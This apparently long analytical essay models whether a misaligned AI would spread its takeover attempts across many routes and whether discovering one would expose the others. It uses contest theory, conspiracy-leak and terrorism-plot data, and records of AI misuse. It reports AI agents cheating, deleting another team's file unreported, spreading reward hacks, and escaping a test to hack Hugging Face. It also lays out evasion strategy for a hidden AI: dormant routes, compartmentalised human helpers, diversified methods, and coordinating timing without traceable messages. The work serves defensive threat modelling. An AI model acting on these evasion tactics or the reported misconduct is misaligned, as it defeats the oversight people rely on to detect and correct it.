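Economists have studied a similar problem in contests where an attacker can succeed by winning on any one front, so the defender has to hold them all. These contests are related to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited forces among several battlefields. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), the mathematician Émile Borel described the first version of the game in 1921. Players usually have to randomise how they divide their forces, because an opponent could exploit a predictable split.

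Clark and Konrad (2007) found in *Asymmetric Conflict* that many fronts put the defender at a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts, even a defender with an advantage on every one can expect to gain nothing from the contest, and sometimes gives up without a fight.

Their attacker strikes every target because their model decides who wins by what Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, call the lottery rule. Each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total force there, so doubling its force less than doubles its chance. The outcome at each target is independent of the outcomes at the others.

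Kovenock and his co-authors give an example with four targets, in which winning is worth 40 tokens to the attacker and 200 to the defender. Each side does best by dividing its tokens equally among the targets. The attacker puts 3.2 tokens on each and the defender puts 16.1, about five times as much. This gives the attacker a one-in-six chance at each target and a 52% chance of taking at least one, which is enough to win. If it put all its tokens on one target instead, its chance would be 44%.

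Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, reach the opposite conclusion by assuming instead that the side with more force at a target always wins it, as the highest bidder wins an auction. If the targets have no backups, the attacker in their model strikes at most one, choosing both the target and the amount of force at random.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) explain that the defender can strengthen and weaken all its defences together without using more resources on average. Suppose every target has the same defence, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 tokens. An attack with 20 tokens succeeds half the time. Attacking a second target with another 20 doesn't raise the odds of success, because either both attacks succeed or both fail. Putting all 40 tokens on one target would guarantee success.

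Even if the defences varied independently, two attacks with 20 tokens each would succeed only 75% of the time, so concentrating the tokens on one attack would still be better. The contrast with Clark and Konrad therefore depends on how much extra force helps as well as on whether the defences are correlated.

Real attacks may follow either rule. In AISI's Zero Energy test, hacking looked more like the auction, since GPT-6.2 Astra won every run and GPT-5.6 Sol won none, although all the runs were on one network. Persuasion looks more like the lottery, since an argument that fails with one person may work on another. An AI might therefore concentrate on one network but approach many possible helpers, if it could do so without anyone reporting it.

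People don't always spread their efforts when they should. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play the four-target game for 40 rounds each, taking turns at attack and defence. Under the auction rule, attackers struck at most one target in 81–89% of rounds, depending on the size of the prize, much as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule, they should have struck all four, but they did so in only 24–32% of rounds and struck at most one in just over half of them.

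When the prize was 40, lottery attackers who didn't greatly overspend would have earned an average of about 6.7 tokens a round by attacking all four targets, compared with 3.8 by attacking one. Including those who greatly overspent almost eliminated the advantage. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that students found it natural to concentrate on one target because they needed only one success. A misaligned AI might not share that tendency, so human behaviour may be a poor guide to how many routes it would try.

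### Having options without using them

Even an attacker that strikes only once benefits from having many possible targets. Under Kovenock and Roberson's auction rule, with the same prizes of 40 and 200, the attacker wins 40% of the time when there are four targets and 75% when there are ten, although it still attacks only one. The defender doesn't know which one to protect, and guarding all ten takes so many resources that half the time it guards none.

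A government probably wouldn't leave its country undefended to save money. But a bank or a cloud company might consider only its own losses, and spend much less on security than the danger to everyone else would justify.

More fronts also hurt defenders who have a fixed budget and cannot save any of it. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) restates an earlier result for players whose spending must match their budgets on average. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources wins 95% of the time with one front, 50% with ten fronts and 25% with twenty.

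Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn then let the defender have several kinds of resources, some of which work against more than one kind of attack, while the attacker needs a separate resource for each kind. When there are two kinds of attack, they prove that the attacker can do no better than choose one kind at random and put all its effort into it. An AI whose copies could switch easily from hacking to persuasion would be less specialised than this attacker.

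Backups help the defender. If each of the ten targets has a backup and the attacker has to defeat both, the attacker's chance of success under the same auction rule falls from 75% to 50%. It still chooses one target, but now attacks that target's backup at the same time. An AI that breaks into two systems at once might therefore be carrying out one plan rather than hedging.

A group of attackers may also leave the work to one member. Kovenock and Roberson describe a model by Chowdhury and Topolyan in which everyone in the group benefits if any one attack succeeds, but each attacker uses its own resources. Only one of them attacks, because the others prefer to leave the effort to someone else. Separate AIs might behave this way if they expected to share the benefits of a takeover. Copies that cared only about a common goal would not have this reason to hold back.

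In all these contests, a failed attack wastes the attacker's effort but doesn't help the defender find the attacker's other attacks. If it did, the attacker would have more reason to strike fewer targets, even under the lottery rule. An AI facing that risk could leave most of its routes unused, with no accounts or accomplices to find, while people would still have to spend resources guarding against those routes.

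## How secrecy has held in human plots with many parts

Human plots offer some evidence about how quickly secrets come out. Researchers who have studied government programmes, terrorist plots and covert operations disagree about whether bigger plots are easier to detect.

### Leaks from people who know

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His model has N people who know a secret. Each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. The chance of exposure within t years is

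L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes used three scandals to estimate p. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic tests at the FBI. For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

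| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then applied the lowest rate to the conspiracy theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known of a hoax, it would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. A vaccine cover-up by the 22,000 staff of two public health bodies would have reached the same chance of exposure after about 35 years. To keep the risk below 5%, a conspiracy could include 2,531 people if it had to last five years, but only 125 if it had to last a century.

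The formula probably understates the risk of exposure for very large conspiracies. Because φ can't exceed 1, the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, even if a billion people know. Adding up each person's leak rate instead would cut the moon-landing figure to about 1.8 years.

Readers soon found a different mistake. Grimes had also modelled conspiracies whose members gradually die, and in his graphs the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equation. The mistake did not affect the figures above, because they assume a constant number of conspirators.

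The weak data are harder to fix. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases were too few and that the numbers of people involved were guesses. The figure for PRISM includes the NSA's entire staff, "from director down to janitor". If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher.

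Robbins also pointed out that the sample includes only secrets that came out. Suppose ten agencies each hid something similar for six years, and only one of the secrets came out. Applying Grimes's method to that one alone would give a leak rate about seven times too high. Grimes acknowledged this bias but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check without a list of conspiracies that stayed secret.

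The sample also includes no small groups, which matter most for an AI with a few human helpers. At the lowest rate, a group of ten would have only a 0.04% chance of being exposed within ten years. That is hard to believe, because most of the lone terrorists studied by Gill, Horgan and Deckert told family or friends what they intended.

### Do larger plots fail more often?

If any member might leak the plot, larger plots should fail more often. The company Risk Management Solutions built this expectation into its terrorism model. According to ProgramBusiness, the model assumes that the authorities are twice as likely to foil a three-person plot as a one-person plot, and up to 95% likely to foil a ten-person plot. A 26% chance that each member gives the plot away would produce roughly this pattern.

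Data on actual plots show the opposite. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), from START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, analysed 504 terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. The table leaves out plots for which the researchers lacked the relevant information.

| Feature of the plot | Plots | At least partly successful |
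|---|---|---|
| One participant | 205 | 50% |
| Two or three participants | 132 | 61% |
| Four or more participants | 138 | 73% |
| Up to two known preparatory acts | 147 | 68% |
| Three to five acts | 64 | 61% |
| Six to ten acts | 50 | 54% |
| More than ten acts | 81 | 23% |

Preparatory acts include planning meetings and the theft of weapons. START's researchers suggest that an attack needs roughly the same preparation however many people take part. A lone attacker has to do all of it, while members of a group can divide it up so that none of them attracts much attention. The researchers admit that this is largely conjecture.

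An AI that added routes would also add preparatory acts, which the lower half of the table links to failure. But that link may be partly an artifact of the data. Most of the known acts come from criminal charges, and an informer who joins a plot early can give prosecutors a long list of them. The data also leave out people who gave up before anyone noticed.

Plots with no more than three weeks of known preparation succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 66% for those that took between three weeks and three months. This fits the earlier model, in which slow routes give investigators more time. However, plots that took more than four months still succeeded 60% of the time, so the risk did not rise steadily with preparation time.

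Other studies disagree about how group size affects a plot's success. Nottingham Trent University (2024) reports that in England and Wales 30% of lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40% of pairs and 41% of people in larger groups. The sample had only 44 lone attackers, so chance could explain the gap. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work by Kevin Strom and others that found lone jihadists more successful than groups. Jihadist plots in the United States also fail far more often than the plots in the table. START (2017) counted 121 since February 1993, of which only 15 succeeded completely. The kind of plot and how hard the police are looking for it may matter more than the number of plotters.

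Research that Gruenewald and colleagues review also found that investigations of routine crimes stopped nearly 20% of terrorist plots, and that informers or tips from the public stopped another 40%. An investigator interested only in fraud could similarly catch an AI that committed it to pay for a more ambitious route.

### More plots than investigators can watch

A hedging AI would have many secrets instead of one, and investigators might not have time for them all. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) studies this problem in counterterrorism, using the mathematics that companies use to plan call centres. Terrorist plots are the callers, and undercover agents are the staff. The agents can't see which plots are waiting, so they have to find each one before they can deal with it, and plots that nobody finds in time become attacks.

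In Kaplan's model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of hidden plots multiplied by the number of free agents. An agent who finds a plot stays with it until the arrests, so they can't search for others. In his first example, terrorists start 100 plots a year, and each takes an average of a year to carry out. Thirty agents stop 60% of the plots, and about 40 are under way undetected at any moment.

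Kaplan then used suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007 as an example. Bombers succeeded an average of 19 times a year, and unpublished figures from Israel's security agency suggested that it stopped another 66 attacks a year, or 78% of the total. If each attack took three months to prepare, as Kaplan assumed, an average of 4.75 undetected plots were under way at once (19 per year × 0.25 years).

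The number of Israeli agents is secret, so Kaplan assumed 50 teams. He also assumed that a team spent about three weeks on each case and that only one case in ten was real. On average, about four teams would be following real plots and 37 following false leads, leaving nine to look for new plots.

To see what would happen if the teams were overwhelmed, he raised the number of plots from 85 a year to 2,500. Nearly every team was then busy, and about 446 undetected plots were under way. By his equations, the teams would stop only 29% of the plots.

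Smaller increases have much less effect. By the same equations, if terrorists started twice as many plots as in the Israeli example, the share stopped would fall only from 78% to 76%. With ten times as many, it would still be 59%. So an AI that went from one route to ten would gain little from overstretching investigators who already handled dozens of cases a year.

False leads would do more damage. If free teams were drawn into false leads ten times as often, they would stop only 31% of the original 85 plots. Kaplan notes that terrorists have good reason to spread false information, and an AI could write thousands of convincing tips for very little money. But investigators who received a flood of false tips would know that someone was trying to distract them.

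Governments can also hire more investigators. *Optimal control of a terror queue* (Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) models how a government should vary the number of agents over time to balance their cost against the damage from attacks. A government facing 2,500 plots a year would probably not keep the same 50 teams.

Kaplan and Grimes make opposite assumptions about how exposure spreads. In Kaplan's model, c is zero because infiltrating one plot never leads an agent to another, whereas in Grimes's model c is one because a single leak ends everything. Most real organisations probably fall between the two.

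### A network built from separate groups

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive sent agents into occupied France to organise resistance. One of its largest networks, Prosper, was based in Paris, and many of its members knew one another. In June 1943 the Germans caught its leader, Francis Suttill, and his radio operator. They arrested hundreds more people over the following months.

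Francis Cammaerts, another British agent, had arrived in March 1943 to join a network in the southeast. He thought its members were careless and moved away. Within weeks the Germans arrested two of the network's leaders, Peter Churchill and Odette Sansom. Cammaerts built a new network, Jockey, out of small groups that knew little about each other. He could contact them, but they did not know where to find him. Jockey outlasted both Prosper and the network he had come to join, and was still working when the Allies landed in southern France in August 1944.

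Separation may not be the only reason for this success, because Italian troops, who were less thorough than the Germans, occupied much of the southeast until September 1943. Separation also put Cammaerts at risk, because he had to travel constantly to keep his groups working together. Just before the landings, the Germans arrested him at a roadblock. His colleague Christine Granville used threats and a bribe to get him released.

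### American attempts to overthrow governments

Being discovered does not always stop a plotter. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, according to the reviews of her book by Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) in *Roundtable 13-3*. Only 39% of the covert attempts replaced the leader they targeted.

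O'Rourke found that most of the operations did not stay covert. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich (2018) go further and argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". Some of the exposed operations still succeeded. Exposure defeats a plot only when people discover it in time and are strong enough to stop it.

Exposure did not stop further attempts either. In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and were defeated within three days, and the American role was soon obvious. That November, President Kennedy approved a new covert programme against the Cuban government. In the Dominican Republic, the United States at different times supported assassination, a coup, dissident groups and its preferred election candidates, and intervened openly. Ryan Grauer, a reviewer in Rovner and colleagues' roundtable, calls this "remarkable persistence"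 with a strategy that usually failed.

Governments that survived an American attempt were considerably more likely to come into military conflict with the United States over the next ten years. But none of them could shut down the CIA, whereas a developer can shut down an AI that runs only on its servers. The American record is therefore a better guide to an AI that has already escaped or has powerful protectors than to one that its developer can still shut down.

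### Copies, logs and human helpers

Copies of an AI wouldn't expose a plot by getting drunk, boasting to a friend or selling a story to a newspaper. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all spoke up because they objected to what their organisations were doing, but copies that shared a goal might include no dissenters. A thousand extra copies could therefore add much less risk of betrayal than a thousand extra people, unless their developer had managed to train them to report wrongdoing.

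The copies would still leave logs, such as records of the commands they ran, the messages they sent and the files they opened. Investigators who have just learned what to look for can search logs from months earlier without relying on a witness's memory or willingness to talk, provided that the company kept the logs and the AI hasn't altered them. Dividing the work among copies may also hide less than dividing it among people. Ten people can each buy one part of a bomb from a different shop so that no shopkeeper sees the whole purchase, but if ten copies run on the same company's servers, the company may have a record of everything they did.

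Logs are useful only if someone reads them and takes them seriously. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about problems with the FBI's tests, and they ignored him. A company that made money from an AI might be just as slow to act on a worrying log.

An AI that relies on human helpers faces the same risks of leaks and defections as a human plot. Suppose it has 20 helpers who know what they are involved in. At the leak rate Grimes estimated for the FBI, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one of them exposed it within five years. If each helper had a 1% chance of talking in any year, that chance would rise to about 60%, however discreet the AI's copies were. There is too little evidence from human plots to tell which estimate is closer. Helpers can also leave the AI, as many recruits leave cults, and take what they know with them.

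Like Cammaerts, an AI could contact each helper under a different name, so that none of them could identify the others. It would have more trouble checking who its helpers were. Gruenewald and colleagues report that the FBI has stopped jihadist plots mainly by introducing informers and undercover agents to suspects. If an AI recruited strangers online, one of its most helpful recruits might be working for the police.

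## Would one discovery expose the rest?

Cammaerts's groups in occupied France could survive one another's arrest because they knew little about one another and shared little. Copies of an AI share the same weights and habits, often run on machines owned by the same few companies, and can all be withdrawn or retrained together by their developer. These similarities are reasons to expect c, the chance that one discovery ends all the other routes, to be high. But an AI could send its routes through different companies, countries and people, where they would leave different traces and each investigator would see only part of the operation.

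### Why AI systems might be alike

AI safety researchers use the word "homogeneity" for how similar the advanced AIs in use at any one time will be. Some expect it to be high, partly because of cost. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train a rival. An organisation that does train its own will probably stick to a proven method, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones, so new models could inherit the old ones' faults. On this view, the leading AIs will probably be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned.

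Developers may also copy one another's models more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. A model trained on another model's answers could pick up some of that model's habits, so even rival companies' models might make similar mistakes.

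When cases are similar, investigators can apply what they learn from one to the others. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then used the patterns it found among them to improve its automatic detection.

A developer can also end routes that nobody has discovered by withdrawing the model. According to *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, the US government effectively banned Anthropic from offering a new model to users outside the country, and the company withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos entirely. If a misaligned copy had been working through a customer's account, it would have lost that route when customers lost access. But a developer can still run a withdrawn model internally, so a copy hidden on the developer's machines might carry on.

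One critic of the homogeneity argument expected AIs to share their basic design but differ in fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular work. If fine-tuning affects a model's goals, a version that reviews contracts might be safe while a version that trades shares is not. A defender replied that fine-tuning a very general model mostly determines which task it does, and does not change its goals. The critic also asked why misaligned AIs should all have the same wrong goal. That question still lacks a good answer, since two models could both deceive their developers and have quite different goals.

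The critic's most useful suggestion was to always specify what is homogeneous. Two copies with the same goals would be likely to cooperate, but if they run on unrelated machines, they would be hard to trace to each other. Two models with different goals would be unlikely to cooperate, but easy to trace to each other if the same cloud company holds their records.

### How much current models differ

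Models from different companies differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this in AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

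OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also varied widely among Google's models, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Sharing a company or a way of training therefore does not make these models equally likely to cheat.

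The averages are less informative about whether catching one model would help catch another. Suppose one model cheats in 4% of runs and another in 50%. The first model's cheats might all come in scenarios where the second also cheats using the same trick, in which case a detector built for one would work on both. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same rate, 4.1%, but could have cheated in different scenarios. Researchers would have to compare the models scenario by scenario to measure the overlap, and even then, cheating on a task is very different from seeking power.

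Several of the worst scores belonged to models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot whose weights anyone can download. If someone finds a serious fault in one of these models, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

Agents that start out behaving differently can also become more alike by working together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

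In one experiment, 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheating.

Misconduct can be correlated without a shared plan, and discovering one case may not stop the others. A manager who caught an agent cheating but left the cheat in the shared record would have let the rest of the team see it. However, the way the cheating spread would also help an investigator who caught one agent and then checked its neighbours. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

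### What one company can see

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the best evidence on how much a single discovery exposes. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and succeeded in a handful of the intrusions.

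The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the detailed work. At its busiest, it performed several operations a second, which no human team could do. To get Claude's help, the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. These deceptions worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

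Each victim could have seen only the attack on its own network, but Anthropic could see all the attacks because they passed through Claude. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the organisations affected. For the part of the campaign that relied on Claude, c was therefore close to one, even though the targets had little to do with one another.

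Other parts of the campaign may have survived. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks, and banning a Claude account does not lock an intruder out of a network. Ten days is also long enough for an attacker who notices the first bans to move elsewhere. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, so it would have missed anything the group did with another company's model.

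Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives further examples from December 2025 to August 2026. Several groups of criminals seemed to be working separately, each with its own tools and routines. Despite these differences, the company compared their methods and aims and concluded that they were all part of the operation run by ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One member had also left the address of one of his servers, and several access codes, where investigators could find them.

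But the same gang stole access keys to AI services from its victims, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the key's owner, so an investigator who has identified one of the gang's accounts may not connect it with those requests.

Attackers can also use AI to limit what defenders gain from a discovery. A Russian espionage group in the same report had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Normally, a security company that identifies malicious software can protect all its customers against it. If the attacker replaces the software within hours, that protection may come too late to expose the group's other intrusions. A misaligned AI able to write software could do the same.

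By late 2026 many attackers were avoiding the big providers' controls. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. The agency attributed their low cost largely to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a model's API, the connection through which other software can use it, without the developer's permission.

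Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. If they buy resold access instead, their requests are recorded but may be mixed with those of many other customers, under a name that belongs to none of them. In either case, nobody has the view of the user's activity that Anthropic had when it discovered the espionage campaign.

These attackers still have some things in common. The NCSC named one program, Artex, as the hacking framework attracting the most attention, and found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Attackers who have never met may leave similar traces if they all use Artex, so a bank that learned to recognise those traces could detect many of their attacks. That would block attacks but not reveal who was behind them.

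Human attackers carried out both the espionage campaign and the attacks in the NCSC's warning, and for them the model is a tool. If Anthropic bans them, they can switch to another company's model and keep the same aims. A misaligned AI can't switch so easily, because its goals are in its own weights. It could use another model as an assistant, but if its developer withdrew every copy of it, it could no longer pursue any of its routes. The record of human attackers therefore probably understates c for an AI that runs only on its developer's servers, though it may be a fair guide for one that has copied itself elsewhere.

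According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were pursuing one goal that OpenAI had given them, so the incident is not evidence about whether investigators could connect several separate routes to power.

### Safeguards that fail together

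People use several safeguards against misaligned AI in case one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the safeguards failing independently. A single safeguard with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failure leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is higher than with the single safeguard.

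Dung is a philosopher and Mai a computer scientist. They examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe, and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one:

- Developers may be unwilling to accept the technique's cost, which includes any loss of performance.
- AI may become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump.
- A model may start to deceive its developers early in training.
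- Several AIs may collude.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may make a model misaligned in general.
- Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it.
- A model may apply its safety training in a dangerous way when it meets a new situation.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
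| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using principles that people wrote | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue against each other and a person judges who won | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
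| Iterated amplification | A person breaks a task into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. Using all three therefore adds much less safety than using three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only condition that clearly defeats both. It also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI, which would probably be less capable than ordinary models and so less attractive to companies.

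Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their counts give a likely problem the same weight as an unlikely one. Their summary lists two weaknesses for iterated amplification, but their discussion adds that it may be prone to deception and collusion, which would make four. This inconsistency doesn't affect the overlap among the first three techniques.

If several companies rely on the same few techniques, a condition that defeats those techniques could produce misaligned AIs at all of those companies at about the same time, even if the AIs had never communicated. A misaligned AI would then have possible allies, and people would have fewer trustworthy systems to use as monitors.

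The same arithmetic applies to monitors, which have already missed misconduct by AI systems. Suppose an AI has ten routes, each in a different company, and each company's monitor has a 20% chance of detecting the route it watches. If the companies all use the same monitor, and it detects this AI's methods either everywhere or nowhere, there is an 80% chance that all ten routes go undetected. If the monitors are independent, that chance is about 11%.

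Correlation therefore hurts defenders before the first discovery and helps them afterwards. Monitors with different blind spots make the first discovery more likely, because only one has to notice something. Once a route has been found, defenders can use its connections to other routes to find those too, especially if investigators share what they learn. If ten companies used different monitors but never spoke to one another, one of them would probably discover the route it was exposed to, and the other nine routes would probably be missed.

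Organisations that each discover part of an AI's misconduct may not tell each other. Anthropic shares what it learns about misuse with the authorities and with other companies when it thinks this is appropriate. But a bank may not want to publicise that an AI has defrauded it, and police forces in two countries may not realise that they are investigating the same AI. A company that discovered misconduct by its own model would also have a commercial reason to treat it as an isolated fault.

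### What each side needs to be correlated

Optimists and pessimists both tend to assume correlation or independence depending on which helps their argument. Optimists assume that detection is correlated, so catching one copy exposes the others, but that the AIs' misjudgements are independent, so at least one acts too early and gives people a warning. Pessimists assume that the AIs share motives, so none of them reports the rest, but that their plans fail independently, so having many plans raises the chance that one succeeds.

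Optimists expect one discovered copy to expose the rest, and they also expect some copy to act too early and be discovered. These expectations look inconsistent, because copies similar enough to give one another away might also judge the moment to act in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 misaligned copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is strong enough to act. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If they all reason identically from the same information, the chance is only 0.1%, but if the mistake happens, all of them act at once. Researchers who expect AIs to be similar do predict fewer warnings, because similar AIs could wait and act together.

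But copies that reason in the same way can still reach different conclusions, because they work in different places. One copy might find an unguarded bank account that no other copy knows about. If it took the money and the bank noticed, the developer could search the records of all 1,000 copies. So the optimists' two claims are consistent when the copies face different situations but their records are kept in one place.

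If one company's model made a bid for power early and blundered, that would alert people to the general danger, and other companies might look harder at their own models. But investigators wouldn't learn from it the address of a server that another company's model had rented.

The pessimists' combination can also be consistent, because copies with the same goal can use different methods. One copy could earn money through a legal business in one country while a second broke into computers in another, each with its own accounts and human helpers. A bank's new fraud check would not stop the break-ins. The AI would have to create these differences deliberately, since its copies would otherwise tend to fail together.

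Pessimists would have a harder time arguing that none of the copies would act too early. The copies could agree on a time by sending messages, but investigators might trace those messages from one route to another. If they sent no messages, each copy would have to decide alone when to act, and one might misjudge. They could avoid both problems by waiting for the same public event, such as their developer's announcement that it was about to retire them. That would work only if every copy recognised the signal and was ready when it came. The copies also could not choose the date.

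Some pessimists also expect AIs from rival companies to cooperate. Different designs would make their plans less likely to fail together, but would also give us less reason to assume that the AIs wanted the same thing. The AIs would have to find one another and make a deal, and any of them might do better by reporting the offer.

Whether one discovery would expose the rest depends largely on where the AI runs. If every copy is on its developer's servers, the developer can search all their records and shut them all down, so a single discovery could plausibly end every route. If people can download the weights, or the AI has stolen them, copies with the same goal could be running on machines that no one company can search. Investigators who found one copy could study its behavior and tell other people what to look for, but they would still have to find the remaining copies one by one.

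## Does a failed attempt leave a second chance?

If people discover one of an AI's schemes, copies of the AI on other machines or a later model with similar goals may be able to try again. Their chances depend on how quickly people improve their defences and how quickly AI improves.

Suppose an AI's first attempt at takeover has a 20% chance of success. If each later attempt has the same independent chance, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, ten attempts give it about a 35% chance, and further attempts barely increase that.

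| What happens after each failure | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next attempt still has a 20% chance | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| The next attempt has half the chance | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| The next attempt's chance rises by 5 percentage points | 40% | 84% | Over 99% |
| The chance stays at 20%, but there is a 50% risk that people stop the AI for good | 28% | 33% | 33% |

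If each failure halves the AI's chance of success on the next attempt and carries a 50% risk of ending the project, unlimited attempts give it an overall chance of only about 25%, hardly better than a single attempt.

A failed attempt can halve the AI's next chance of success only if the next target learns from it. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports an attack that Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described to American senators. An AI system directed a human attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A utility elsewhere that still uses the defaults remains vulnerable to the same attack, and Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lacked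 the staff and money to monitor their networks well.

The next attempt may also come from a better model. If each new model is twice as likely as the last to beat the same defences, and changes made after each failure halve the chance of success, the chance stays at 20% for every attempt.

### Would the first attack come too early?

An AI that attacks before it is ready could ruin the plans of better-prepared AIs. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) names this effect after a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

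In titotal's model, 1,000 AIs are secretly preparing to take over. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs to reach its target, such as an 80% chance of winning. The right answer is ten years. The guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. But the AI with the lowest guess attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. The first attack didn't come close to ten years in any of the runs.

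With only ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years, and it is still almost always premature. With three, it has a reasonable chance (12.5%) of coming on time, which requires all three to guess at least ten years.

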